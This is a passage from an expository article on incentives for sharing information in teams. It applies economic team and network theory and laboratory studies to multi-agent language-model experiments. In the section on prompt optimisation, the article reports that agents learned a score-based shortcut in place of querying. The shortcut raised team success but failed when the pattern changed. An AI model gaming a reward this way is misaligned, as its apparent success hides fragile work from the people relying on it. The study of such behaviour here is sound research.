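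A firm cannot do this with its profits, because giving each of the four agents the whole efficient output of 7.40 would require $4\times7.40$, or 29.6. Kirstein and Cooter analyse a contract that comes close. Each member pays a fixed fee to an "Anti-Sharer", who collects the output and pays each member its full value. If the Anti-Sharer is an outsider, the members work efficiently. But in the star, the outsider would need fees totalling about 22.2 to break even and would lose 3 for every extra unit the team produced, so it would have reason to disrupt the work.

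A team member who takes on this role stops working. With a leaf as the Anti-Sharer, the star's total after costs is 2.07, well below the efficient 2.95 but more than twice what equal shares achieve. With the hub as the Anti-Sharer, the total is 1.50. Kirstein and Cooter find that the contract is more likely to beat sharing in larger teams, and less likely to do so when efforts are strong complements, because one member's idleness then makes the others less productive.

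A reward in software is a number, so developers can give the same reward to four agents or four hundred without anyone having to fund the copies. Holmström's theorem applies only when the agents' rewards add up to the output, so it does not limit what the developers can do.

### Fixed budgets and private costs

The theorem also assumes that an agent loses something by exerting effort and that the others do not share this loss. An agent with a fixed number of tokens may have no such loss. If it cares only about its share of the team's score, and unused tokens are worth nothing to it, its payoff is $s_iY$. For any positive share, this payoff is highest when the team's score is highest, so the size of the share does not affect how the agent divides its budget. A divided reward can therefore cause severe free-riding in total effort without distorting the choice between producing and informing.

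Dividing the reward, without copying it in full to every agent, would therefore also have corrected the choice of the orchestrator with eight subagents. If all nine agents pooled their output and took a ninth each, the orchestrator would receive 0.89 if it only communicated and 0.22 if it only produced, before subtracting effort.

Giving each agent a full copy of the team reward, rather than a share of it, can change whether an agent communicates when doing so lowers its own reward. Suppose a note raises the team's score by 4, and training deducts 1.5 from the sender's reward for the tokens it uses. A sender that receives a quarter of the team reward gains 1 and loses 1.5, so it stays silent, while one that receives a full copy gains 4 and sends the note. In general, the sender sends the note only if its share of the team reward exceeds the penalty divided by the team's gain, which is 0.375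 here. Experimenters have tested a threshold of this kind with language-model agents.

### Private incentives that remain

A copied reward does not remove private incentives that the developers add to it. If each agent also incurs a penalty of $t$ per unit of effort, its condition becomes $x_i=1-t+\beta\sum_jG_{ij}x_j$. A penalty of 0.3 lowers every effort by 30%. If only the hub incurs the penalty, its effort falls from 1.82 to 1.48, and each leaf's falls from 1.36 to 1.30 because working with a less active hub is less productive. Whether this is a shortfall depends on what the penalty represents. An operator who pays for tokens should want agents to use fewer of them, so the planner's calculation should also include a penalty equal to that expense. Any part of the penalty that does not reflect a real expense distorts effort.

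Local bonuses have a similar effect on how agents use a fixed budget. The literature agent from the opening example had three searches left. Suppose each search for its own review adds 1 point to the report's score, a search to confirm the company's name for the industry agent adds 3, and a search to check that the researcher still works there adds 1.5. With only the copied reward, the literature agent runs both checks and one search of its own, and the report gains 5.5 points. If it also earns a 1-point bonus for each search that improves its own section, it replaces the second check with another search of its own, and the report gains 5 points. With a 2.5-point bonus, it replaces both checks, and the report gains 3 points.

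Rewarding agents for outperforming one another is worse. Suppose the literature agent receives the team's score plus the difference between its own section's score and the industry section's. If confirming the company's name adds 3 points to the industry section, the literature agent gains 3 from the team's score but loses 3 in the comparison, for a total of 0. A search for its own review adds 1 to each part of its reward, for a total of 2, so it prefers that search. Holmström explains that comparisons are still attractive because, when the same luck affects everyone, a teammate's result helps show how much of an agent's result was due to its own effort. But he warns that they harm cooperation, or encourage collusion, among people who work together.

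Private costs also give agents a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the industry agent's effort $x$ adds $\theta x$ to the team's score and costs it $x^2/2$, and only the literature agent knows $\theta$, the true value of the lead. With a copied reward, the industry agent sets its effort equal to what it believes $\theta$ is. If the true value is 1 and the literature agent reports 2, the industry agent raises its effort from 1 to 2. The score rises by 1, which the literature agent receives in full, while the industry agent's cost rises by 1.5. An industry agent that expects this will discount what it reads, which makes honest reports less useful too.

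The problem goes away if every agent's reward also subtracts everyone's costs. The agents then meet Marschak and Radner's definition of a team, which *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006) quotes as "an organization the members of which have only common interests". Holmström's definition requires only that the members' inputs are related. A system where each agent receives a copy of the output but bears its own costs falls between the two definitions, because the agents agree about the value of the result but not about who should do the work.

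Human teams face this problem too, along with divided rewards. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) gives the example of professional cycling, in which each rider knows more than the managers about how fit he is on the day. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained that his team had worked for its overall contender on a day when the contender was ill and Cavendish was strong. *How to share it out* (2017) shows that a simple contract based on rankings can lead partners to share information and then work efficiently in a wide range of situations. Comparing teammates can therefore encourage sharing if the contract is designed to do so, although the simple bonus for outscoring a teammate discourages it.

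### When silence and ignoring support each other

Even agents with identical interests can settle on a bad outcome. The general argument for copying shows that the efficient choices are an equilibrium, but there may be others. At one of these, no agent can improve the team's result alone, but the team might do much better if two agents changed their choices together.

Suppose the literature agent can write a note or stay silent, and the industry agent can check for notes or ignore them. The report scores 10 if the agents neither write nor check. Writing and checking each use tokens that would otherwise add 1 point to the report. A note that the industry agent reads adds 4 points. Both agents receive the full score in the table.

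| | Industry agent checks | Industry agent ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Literature agent writes | 12 | 9 |
| Literature agent stays silent | 9 | 10 |

It is an equilibrium for the literature agent to write a note and the industry agent to check for it, with a score of 12. It is also an equilibrium for the literature agent to stay silent and the industry agent to ignore notes, with a score of 10. If the industry agent ignores notes, writing one lowers the score to 9, so the literature agent does better by staying silent. If the literature agent stays silent, checking also lowers the score to 9, so the industry agent does better by ignoring the channel.

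Each agent already receives the full benefit of anything it does for the other, so neither is free-riding. The literature agent stays silent because it thinks the industry agent is unlikely to check for a note. Writing one gives up 1 point for a chance at 4, so the literature agent should write if the chance that the industry agent checks is more than one in four. Likewise, the industry agent should check if the chance that there will be a note is more than one in four.

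An intermediary makes the bad equilibrium harder to leave. If the orchestrator has to forward the note, and the orchestrator and the industry agent each do their part with independent probability $p$, the note gets through with probability $p^2$. The literature agent then needs $p$ to be above one half. All three agents may have to change their behaviour before any of them sees an improvement.

The star with a copied reward has no such trap. Its total after costs has a single peak, so at any other point at least one agent can improve the result by acting alone. Communication is more prone to traps because it often involves a fixed cost, and half a note that nobody reads adds no value. Training can also fail to reach the good outcome because credit assignment is difficult.

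A larger share of the reward cannot get the literature agent to share its notes, because each agent already receives the full reward. Telling the literature agent that the industry agent will check for notes can, if the literature agent believes it. The designer can also put every note into the industry agent's context, so that the industry agent doesn't have to decide whether to check.

The designer could also give a temporary bonus to just one of the two agents. If the literature agent receives slightly more than 1 point for writing a note, it writes whether or not anyone reads. The industry agent then gains by checking, and once it checks reliably, the designer can withdraw the bonus without losing the notes. Bernstein and Winter (2012) studied a related problem in networks where each agent either works or does not, and looked for contracts under which the only equilibrium is for everyone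 to work. According to Dasaratha and colleagues' summary, when links run both ways, each possible ranking of the agents corresponds to one best contract, so an agent's position in the network does not determine who should receive the most.

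## Laboratory evidence from people in networks

Economists wrote the network models to describe people, so we should check how closely people follow them before judging AI agents by the same models. In a laboratory, experimenters can choose the network and the payoffs and assign people to positions at random. They can then compare what people do with the equilibrium and with the effort that would be best for the group.

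### Complements: the right order, but smaller differences

Gallo and Yan (2015), in *Efficiency and equilibrium in network games*, tested the 2006 game online with 234 people in the United States, who earned $4.79 on average. Each person played 40 rounds on one of four networks, moving to a random position and choosing an effort between 0 and 100 each round. Two of the networks, a circle and a wheel, had nine positions each. In the wheel, a hub was linked to the other eight positions, which formed a ring. The other two networks, with 15 and 21 positions, each had two clusters connected by a node or a short chain. The payoffs followed the 2006 game, with $\alpha = 20$ and a link strength of 0.1, or one-sixth in the largest network.

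| Network | Position | Effort in equilibrium | Average effort, last ten rounds | Best effort for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Any | 25 | 29 | 33 |
| Wheel | Hub | 44 | 51 | 100 |
| Wheel | Ring | 31 | 35 | 66 |
| 15 positions | Well connected | 38 | 39 | 100 |
| 15 positions | Between the clusters | 28 | 30 | 60 |
| 15 positions | Edge | 28 | 28 | 60 |

In the circle, people closed about half the gap between equilibrium effort and the effort that was best for the group. In the wheel they closed about an eighth of it, and in the 15-position network almost none. Gallo and Yan suggest that people in identical positions can settle on a norm of doing a little extra, and that this becomes harder when positions differ. Even in the circle and the wheel, the group earned no more than it would have in equilibrium, because variation in individual choices lowered earnings.

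In the two larger networks, average effort was within about 7% of the equilibrium at every position but one. But each network had only six groups, so the statistical tests could miss fairly large departures. For example, they did not detect a difference at the wheel's hub, where effort was about 15% above the equilibrium.

The exception was the middle of the chain in the 21-position network. This position has two links, but both lead to agents that do little, so its equilibrium effort is only 33, the same as for an agent with a single link to a busy neighbour. Its neighbours also have two links each, but their equilibrium effort is 38. People in the middle position chose 39 on average, close to the 41 that their neighbours chose and above the 35 chosen by those with one link. Gallo and Yan conclude that people base their effort on how many links they have rather than on their place in the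 whole network. This evidence is weak, because their tests could not distinguish 39 from the predicted 33 either.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Relation between Network Centrality and Individual Choice* (2024), Choi, Goyal and colleagues built networks in which a position with more links could have lower centrality, and found that effort followed centrality. Their players saw everyone's choices and payoffs after each round, while Gallo and Yan's saw only their neighbours' choices and their own points. This may be why Choi and Goyal's players learned more about the network as a whole.

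In the main experiment, eight groups of 25 people played each of four games for 40 rounds and earned about £15 each. In one network, five core members were all linked to one another, and each was also linked to four of the twenty people in the periphery. When efforts were complements, the equilibrium effort in this network was 25 in the core and 12.5 in the periphery, and people chose about 21 and 13. The group would have done best with 40, the maximum allowed, in the core and 18 in the periphery. As the model predicted, the core fell further short of these levels than the periphery did, but its shortfall was about 19 instead of the predicted 15. The periphery's shortfall was close to the predicted 5.5.

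The error was in the opposite direction in a random network with complements. The least central people chose about 16, while the model predicted 11.5, and the most central people chose roughly what it predicted. The groups earned more than they would have in equilibrium.

In all four games, people's effort varied less with their network position than the model predicts. If people followed the model exactly, their effort would rise by one unit for each unit of predicted effort, and if they ignored their position, it would not rise at all. Choi and colleagues found increases of 0.65 to 0.88. This range is a useful benchmark for AI agents, because a group whose effort rose only two-thirds as steeply as the model predicts would be following it about as well as people do.

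People come closer to equilibrium when the choice is simpler. In *Experimental Games on Networks* (Charness, Feri and colleagues, 2014), people in networks of five or twenty chose only whether to be active or inactive. When a game had a single equilibrium, they made the equilibrium choice in the overwhelming majority of cases. When choices were strategic complements and people knew the whole network, they settled on the most profitable equilibrium even though a safer one existed. But when they knew only their own number of links and the probability of each possible network, they often chose the safe equilibrium. In an extra treatment, even minimal uncertainty about the network seemed to have this effect.

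Effort does not always rise with the number of links in complements games. In *Network Effects on Strategic Interactions*, Zhang and Du found that people with more neighbours made the socially beneficial choice less often with both complements and substitutes, and that the effect was stronger with substitutes.

### Substitutes: the hub does less, but not nothing

In *Network Structure and Strategic Investments* (2011), Rosenkranz and Weitzel tested Bramoullé and Kranton's game, in which a neighbour's contribution fully replaces one's own. In Utrecht, 300 students, paid €17.63 on average, played in groups of four across all six ways of connecting four people. Each student kept the same position for 20 rounds. In each round, students chose an investment between 0 and 1, then saw what everyone had invested and earned.

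The star has one stable equilibrium, in which the hub invests nothing and each leaf invests 1. In the experiment, the hub invested 0.34 on average and each leaf 0.56. The hub earned 65.5 points a round and each leaf 24.0, compared with 100 and 13.9 in that equilibrium. As with complements, the model predicts the order correctly but overstates the difference.

In all six networks, people with more links invested less on average. People with one link invested between 0.51 and 0.56, those with two between 0.34 and 0.39, and those with three between 0.29 and 0.34. With these payoffs, the group's total is highest in every network when everyone invests the full 1. The people with the most links therefore fell furthest short of that level, as the models predict, though people with one link also fell well short.

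More links raised the average payoff but lowered the share of the possible payoff that groups earned. Groups averaged 34 points in the star and 41 in the full network, where everyone is linked to everyone else. The highest attainable averages are about 52 and 80, so groups earned roughly 66% of the possible total in the star and 51% in the full network.

Exact equilibria were rare, though far more common than chance would produce: only 2.4% of decisions were made in rounds where all four people were in equilibrium. In 17% of decisions, a person invested the right amount given their neighbours' investments. Rosenkranz and Weitzel estimate that payoffs were on average 12% below those of the best equilibrium. Every exact equilibrium that lasted three rounds or more was stable according to the theory. No group reached the star's more profitable but fragile equilibrium, in which the hub supplies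 everyone.

Charness and colleagues found much more equilibrium play with substitutes than Rosenkranz and Weitzel did, probably because their players had two options rather than 101. In their game too, every group leaned towards the same equilibrium, the one where a mistake did less harm, even though another was more profitable. A team left to itself may therefore not find the most efficient division of labour, even if that division is an equilibrium.

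In *Information Acquisition and Exchange in Social Networks*, Goyal, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2015) let people choose their own links. When links cost less, people formed denser networks and invested less in information overall. Each person still had access to about as much information as before, and welfare rose. Lower investment therefore does not always mean that a group has become worse at sharing.

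### Sharing discoveries with rivals

In all these games, benefits travel along the links automatically. In *Network Connectivity and Repeated Interactions in an Information Sharing Dilemma*, Guido, Derex and Romaniuc (2024) instead had players decide whether to share. They placed 300 students in Dijon in 20 networks of 15. In each of 30 rounds, a player combined three objects on a screen and had a 40% chance of discovering a bonus, which raised their score in all later rounds. The player could keep the bonus private or share it with all their contacts, who would then get the same benefit.

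Sharing took no effort and did not reduce a player's own score, but it could lower their place in the final ranking, and each place was worth 4% of their total score. The experimenters varied whether players had two or four contacts, and whether those contacts stayed the same or changed every round.

| Number of contacts | Bonuses shared, same contacts | Bonuses shared, changing contacts | Difference | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
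|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 68% | 13 points | 0.48 |
| 4 | 69% | 64% | 5 points | 0.17 |

Cohen's d is the difference divided by the typical spread between individuals, and 0.48 is usually considered a medium effect. The five-point difference with four contacts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). In a regression on individual decisions, keeping the same contacts raised the odds of sharing by about 94% with two contacts and 27% with four. The tests on the sharing rates treat the 75 people in each condition as independent, but these people belonged to only five networks and reacted to one another. The results are therefore less certain than the tests imply.

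Even the lowest sharing rate was about two-thirds of discoveries, among people with four contacts who changed at random every round. These people could meet again but couldn't count on it, so a player who cared only about money had little reason to share. However, the temptation to withhold was modest, and sharing declined over the 30 rounds when contacts changed, while it stayed stable when they were fixed.

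Repeated contact also changed how much a person could lose by sharing. Someone with the same two contacts throughout could lose at most two places to them, or 8% of the total score, however often they shared. With four fixed contacts they could lose at most 16%, and with changing contacts any of the 14 rivals might benefit. Self-interest could therefore explain some of the difference between the conditions, although a purely self-interested calculation would have affected sharing from the start, and Guido and colleagues found no significant difference between the conditions in the first round.

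### Why people depart from the predictions

Conditional cooperation, which means contributing more when others do, has the most direct support. Guido and colleagues found that people shared more often after receiving more bonuses in the previous round. This response was stronger with fixed contacts, and weaker with four contacts than with two. The finding is an association, because the experiment did not randomly assign how much each player's contacts shared.

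The reputation explanation is an inference, because the experiment varied repeated contact but did not measure what people thought others would conclude about them. Players learned how many of their contacts had shared, but not which ones, so nobody could build a personal reputation. Guido and colleagues also suggest that people with more contacts may feel less accountable, identify less with the group, or hesitate to punish one selfish contact because withholding a bonus hurts the generous ones too, but they did not test these explanations separately. They consider pessimism about larger networks the least likely explanation, because first-round sharing was similar.

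If players had evened out their efforts to make earnings fairer, earnings should have been more equal than in equilibrium. Choi and colleagues found them less equal in three of their four games. However, players changed position every round, so a player who wanted fair earnings over the whole session had little reason to adjust their effort in any single round. The results also do not fit well with a wish to raise the group's total earnings, since payoffs were below the equilibrium level in three of the four games.

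It is less clear whether limited reasoning explains the flatter response to position. Choi and colleagues simulated people who think only a fixed number of steps ahead, but could not consistently reproduce it. A model in which people copy high earners in similar positions worked better, and in all four games it predicted individual choices better than best replies did. The evidence for imitation is statistical fit, however, and one of their follow-up experiments limits how much imitation can explain. When players could no longer see what others earned, and so could not tell whom to copy, their response to position was still too flat in every game.

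Shallow reasoning may also make little difference when links are weak. Rosenkranz and Weitzel cite a 2009 experiment by Ballester and others in which people considered only the part of the network within two links of them. In the earlier star example with complements, walks of up to two steps account for 1.72 of the hub's equilibrium effort of 1.82.

Slow learning explains only part of the gap between equilibrium and actual play. In Choi and colleagues' games, simulated players who always made the best reply to the previous round reached equilibrium within ten rounds. Real players had largely settled by the last ten of their 40 rounds, but at effort levels that differed from equilibrium. Keeping them in fixed positions made them settle faster, but brought them closer to equilibrium in only some of the games. In the substitutes game, Rosenkranz and Weitzel found that groups got better at reaching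 an approximate equilibrium over time only in the star and the full network. Neither of their measures of risk attitudes, a lottery and a questionnaire, helped to explain investment.

### From the laboratory to organisations

Because the experimenters assigned positions at random, these results show that position itself affects effort. Field data can rarely show this because, in a real organisation, able or generous people may attract more contacts. Guido and colleagues point out that the number of contacts also varies with population size.

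The experiments are a weaker guide to how much people under-share at work. Groups of four to 25 people played for a single session, sometimes only about half an hour, with no manager or shared history. Effort reduced a player's points according to a formula, so nobody had to give up time on their own project. Players also knew far more about their incentives than most employees do. Gallo and Yan let people start only after they had answered questions about the payoffs correctly, and Choi and colleagues gave them a calculator. A little uncertainty about the network changed play a lot in Charness and colleagues' games, so effort could be quite different in an organisation, where nobody knows the full table of benefits.

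None of these experiments gave people a limited budget to split between producing and informing. Even in Guido and colleagues' game, sharing took no time and working harder did not produce more discoveries. Because a bonus was worth the same to every contact, players also never had to work out who could use it or explain it to them. The experiments therefore test how people respond to incentives once they know what they have and whom it would help. They do not measure how often people fail to share useful information because they do not realise anyone needs it.

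## Controlled experiments with language-model agents

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Dane Malenfant built a game around the choice between working on one's own task and gathering information for another agent. The experiments with people did not include this choice. He ran the game with four commercial models and fourteen open-weight ones.

### The Dialogue Moral Hazard Game

The agents form a directed ring, in which each agent can help only the next one. The standard game has two agents, so each can help the other. Every agent has its own case, a list of options with visible scores. One option is unsafe, and the agent has to choose the highest-scoring safe one. Only the previous agent in the ring can find out which option is unsafe.

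An episode has four stages. In the observation stage, the agents read their cases. In the work stage, each agent either answers an easy question of its own, which earns 0.35 points, or spends $k$ points (normally 0.10) on a query that reveals which option is unsafe in the next agent's case. In the note stage, an agent that queried can post an anonymous warning on a board that everyone reads. In the final stage, each agent chooses an option. A correct choice earns the agent 0.15 points, and each agent earns another 0.50 if they all choose correctly.

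In one example, an agent's options score 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the option that scores 13 is unsafe. The agent will probably take it unless warned, and both agents will then lose the team reward. With a warning, it takes the option that scores 8.

Answering the question is production effort and querying is communication effort, and an agent cannot do both. Because the game records each stage, we can tell an agent that never queried from one that queried and then wrote a useless note. Some small models queried often but failed to pass on what they learned. Gemma-2-2B queried 78% of the time, but only 9% of agents received a correct warning and acted on it. For OLMo-7B the figures were 77% and 11%. These models had already spent effort to get the information when it was lost, so free-riding is a poor explanation.

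### The share at which querying pays

To isolate the incentive, Malenfant scripted the partner so that it always did its part, and varied the share of the team reward that went to the other agent. The two agents' team rewards add up to 1. If $\alpha$ is the agent's share of this, its payoff is

$$U = 0.35\,L + 0.15\,F + \alpha\,T - k\,Q .$$

$L$ is 1 if the agent answers its own question, $F$ is 1 if its final choice is correct, $T$ is 1 if the team succeeds and $Q$ is 1 if the agent queries. Each is otherwise 0. The script makes $F$ equal to 1 whatever the agent does, and the team succeeds only if the agent queries. Querying therefore pays $0.15+\alpha-k$ and answering the question pays 0.50, so a self-interested agent queries when its share is above

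$$\alpha^* = 0.35 + k .$$

This is the same rule as for the note with a token penalty. Here the team gains 1, and the agent privately loses the query cost plus the 0.35 it gives up. The highest query cost in the experiment was 0.40, so querying was always worthwhile for the group.

Five models each made 3,015 decisions at nine query costs. The table shows how often each model queried when querying would lower its own payoff by 0.05, leave it unchanged, or raise it by 0.05. It also shows how often each model queried across all decisions in which querying would lower its payoff. For each cost, Malenfant also estimated the share at which the model would query half the time. The last column gives the average distance between this estimate and $\alpha^*$.

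| Model | Loss of 0.05 | No difference | Gain of 0.05 | All decisions with a private loss | Mean error of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0% | 68.9% | 100% | 0% | 0.013 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0% | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 14.8% | 100% | 100% | 46.3% | 0.030 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% | 70.2% | – |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% | – |

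Sol and Nemotron behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts for a self-interested agent. Their errors mostly reflect what they did when querying and not querying had equal payoffs. The shares tested around each threshold were 0.05 apart, so a model that always maximised its payoff and never queried when indifferent would have an estimated error of 0.025, close to Nemotron's 0.024.

The small error for Opus is misleading because it reflects only decisions near the threshold. Opus queried in 60 of the 405 decisions in which querying would lose it 0.05, but in 586 of the 990 in which it would lose more. It was about four times as likely to query when it would lose more by doing so, which no model of a self-interested agent predicts. Muse and Fable queried more than half the time at every share and cost, so they have no threshold to estimate.

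Arithmetic errors do not explain the departures. When asked separately which action paid more, Nemotron was right 99.7% of the time and the other four always were. In its short written explanations, Fable typically acknowledged that answering its own question paid slightly more, but rejected the gain because it would lead the other agent to make an unsafe choice. Opus sometimes gave the same reason. These explanations fit the behaviour but do not prove what caused it. They also suggest that the word "unsafe" matters, so Fable might be less willing to share information that carries no such warning, such as the name of a researcher's company.

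The prompt in this experiment listed the models' payoff for each action. The experiment therefore tests whether a model follows a stated incentive, which is easier to establish than whether a subagent with no stated payoff has any incentive.

### When both agents choose for themselves

In the full game, the value of a query also depends on the partner. At the standard cost, each agent earns 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if neither does. If only one queries, it loses 0.10 and its partner earns 0.50. Both querying and neither querying are Nash equilibria, as in the earlier example of the agents that wrote and checked notes. But the condition for querying is much stricter here, since a query raises an agent's expected payoff only if its partner is more than 90% likely to query too.

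Above a cost of 0.15, mutual querying is no longer an equilibrium, but until the cost reaches 0.30, both agents would still earn more if both queried than if neither did. The table shows how often the models queried at each cost.

| Query cost | Sol | Opus | Nemotron | Fable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 49% | 56% |
| 0.10 | 99% | 90% | 39% | 27% |
| 0.15 | 99% | 87% | 36% | 6% |
| 0.20 | 78% | 53% | 31% | 1% |
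| 0.30 | 70% | 46% | 20% | 1% |
| 0.40 | 4% | 13% | 24% | 0% |

Every model queried less as the cost rose, but the isolated choice would have been a poor predictor of how often models queried in the full game. At a cost of 0.20 with an equal split of the team reward, an agent's share is 0.05 below the threshold. Under these terms, Sol never queried in the isolated choice, even though the scripted partner was certain to do its part, but it queried 78% of the time in the full game. Its behaviour in the full game fits a comparison of what both agents would earn together better than a calculation of its own best reply. The isolated prompt stated the private payoff of each action, which may have made Sol treat that payoff as its goal.

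Fable changed in the opposite direction. It helped at a private loss in 97.9% of isolated decisions, but in the full game it queried only 27% of the time at the standard cost and almost never at costs of 0.20 or more. Its teams failed at every query cost, because even when Fable queried, the warning rarely reached the other agent in a usable form. Fable did respond to the team reward, however. Its query rate rose from 0% to 64% when Malenfant raised that reward from 0 to 1 per agent.

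Fable may have behaved differently in the two settings because a query in the isolated choice was certain to prevent a harmful mistake, while in the full game its effect depended on a note being written and read, and on a partner having also queried. The experiment did not test this explanation. Either setting alone would give a misleading picture of Fable, which looked like a free-rider in the full game and an altruist in the isolated choice.

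Nemotron followed private payoffs almost perfectly in isolation, but in the full game it queried less than half the time, even when querying was free. Formatting failures probably explain part of this difference. About three in ten of its agents failed to answer in the required format at some stage, and the game counts a missing work action as a decision not to query.

### Larger groups

The appendix reports the game with up to ten agents in the ring for four of the models.

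| Agents in the ring | Sol queries | Opus queries | Muse queries | Nemotron queries | How likely each other agent must be to query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 90% | 48% | 37% | 90% |
| 3 | 100% | 74% | 33% | 46% | 95% |
| 5 | 97% | 38% | 27% | 41% | 97% |
| 10 | 96% | 15% | 18% | 44% | 99% |

Opus contributes less as the ring grows. The usual explanation for this pattern, a smaller share of the reward, does not apply because each agent earns the same 0.50 from team success whether the ring has two agents or ten. The developers have in effect copied the reward for each agent instead of dividing it. A larger ring does, however, raise the risk that another agent fails. The last column shows how likely each of the others must be to query, in an agent's estimate, for its own query to be worthwhile. If the others act independently, this threshold rises from 90% in a ring of two to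 99% in a ring of ten. The decline for Opus is consistent with growing doubt about the others, although Malenfant did not measure what the agents expected.

Under the all-or-nothing reward, groups that do share can also fail often, even when each member rarely does. Sol's agents queried 96% of the time in rings of ten, but the whole team succeeded in only 69% of episodes. This is about the success rate expected from ten independent agents who are each right 96% of the time.

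None of these results tests whether a central agent under-shares more than a peripheral one. In a ring, exactly one walk of each length starts at every agent, so all agents have the same Bonacich centrality, and the network models predict the same effort and the same shortfall for each. The game can still show whether agents respond to payoffs, costs and group size.

### When agents no longer need to ask

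Malenfant also let the models use GEPA, a method in which a model reads scored records of past episodes and then rewrites its own prompt. For Muse, team success rose from 22% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51% to 0.3%.

The agents had found that the highest-scoring option in the standard version of the game is always the unsafe one, a pattern visible only over many episodes. All three of Muse's optimised prompts told the agent to avoid the top option and take the second. When Malenfant broke the link between score and safety, success with these prompts fell to 12.5%, and when he made the lowest-scoring option the unsafe one, it fell to zero. With its original prompt, Muse succeeded in 89% of episodes under the first change and 100% under the second.

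An optimised agent that never queries withholds nothing its partner needs, though it might look like a free-rider in the logs. As long as the pattern holds, not querying also scores higher. Two agents that answer their own questions and still choose correctly score 1.00 each, compared with 0.55 if both query. However, the team has lost its defence against a change in the pattern.

Similar gains in team success can accompany opposite changes in communication. GEPA brought OLMo3.1-32B to 91% success with queries in 98% of cases, and Qwen3.6-27B to 77% with no queries. Opus reached 100% with each of its three prompts, but it always queried with one and almost never with the other two.

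Training on examples can instead make agents query often with little benefit. After fine-tuning on scripted episodes, the very small Qwen3-0.6B queried 75% of the time, up from 0.4%, but the warnings led to a correct choice for only 6% of agents. The same kind of training raised SmolLM3-3B's team success from under 1% to 65%. SmolLM3-3B also learned to query but, unlike Qwen3-0.6B, it reliably learned to get useful information by doing so.

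### CREDIT: rewarding information that changes the result

Malenfant proposes CREDIT (Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer) to stop optimisation from replacing communication with a shortcut. CREDIT still uses GEPA to suggest new prompts but scores them differently.

For each training case, CREDIT builds four versions that look identical to the agents before they query but differ in which options are unsafe, so a rule based on visible scores can't solve all four. It then replays each version with and without an agent's query and compares the team's results, including the penalty for querying and the reward the agent gave up. A query earns credit only if the agent makes it in all four versions and it improves the result in every one.

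The method trains one step at a time, because a good query looks worthless if the note that follows is wrong. It first trains the decision to query while a script handles the rest, then note writing, then the use of warnings. Finally, it removes the scripts and tests the three steps together. This directly addresses the credit-assignment problem and also keeps the agents from getting stuck in mutual silence.

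With CREDIT prompts, Muse and Opus queried, warned and chose correctly every time in all three versions of the link between score and safety. The open-weight models improved less. In the standard game, OLMo-7B queried 99% of the time, but only 65% of agents received and used a correct warning, and 42% of teams succeeded. Gemma 4B queried about 92% of the time, and its teams succeeded in 26% of episodes. More willingness to share would not help either model much, because most of the remaining loss occurs after the query.

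CREDIT can also lead agents to communicate too much, because the resulting policy does not depend on a pattern. When the lowest-scoring option is the unsafe one, an agent that takes the top option is always right and needs no warning. Opus still queried every time, although none of its queries improved the result. Each pair of agents scored 0.55, but would have scored 1.00 without communicating.

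The staged training and the matched cases probably did more to keep Opus querying than the credit for changing the result. An uninformed partner sometimes guesses correctly, and in those cases a query makes the team worse off. Under CREDIT's strict rule, one such case among the four reduces the credit to zero. All three Opus prompts received zero credit in the final stage, and passed because they could reach the threshold for stopping without any.

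### Public-goods games without a network

Most other experiments with language models use a simpler game. Each agent receives tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. The group does best if everybody contributes everything, but an agent gets back less than one token for each token it contributes. A self-interested agent therefore contributes nothing, regardless of its position in a network or what the others do.

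Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether models that reason at length before answering come closer to that prediction. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each. In each round, every copy chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without this option. OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed an average of 5.4 and 9.2 tokens, respectively, and a quarter of their tokens or less in 69% and 51% of cases. The non-reasoning models GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 13.7 and 18.7 tokens, and always contributed more than a quarter.

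These models have long been superseded, and even among them, more reasoning did not always increase free-riding. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed an average of 12.6 tokens at its high reasoning setting and 9.3 at its low one, though its choices were also more extreme at the high setting. The 2026 results are consistent with this, since Sol and Fable both understood the payoffs of the isolated query perfectly but made opposite choices.

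Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, examined how far ahead models reason, using an idea from studies of people. A level-0 player chooses without strategy, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on towards equilibrium. Six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5, played a ten-round public-goods game in groups of four. People usually begin by contributing about half their tokens and then contribute less each round. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. Agents cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but they didn't defect in the last round even when the prompt identified it.

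Teo concludes that such a model recognises the type of game and plays at a fixed depth, without revising its expectations during the game. This does not hold for every model. According to Teo, a 2026 benchmark by Affonso of 25 models in 38 games found that cooperation collapsed in the last round. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) also reports a shift towards defection near the end of repeated games, in experiments with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large.

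In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models contribute more when others set a good example. Each group of ten combined one or two agents programmed to always contribute everything with copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Without the programmed agents, contributions began at around 55% and usually declined. Adding one programmed agent roughly stopped the decline in the language models' own contributions, and adding two reversed it.

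The models also stated how much they expected the others to give, and they contributed less relative to these expectations when the group included unconditional contributors. They gave more because the rest of the group gave more, even though they became slightly more inclined to free-ride. When Hu and colleagues had them play a single round with strangers, most went back to acting in their own interest. An operator who adds one reliably generous agent to a team might therefore get more sharing only while that agent stays.

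### Who observes whom

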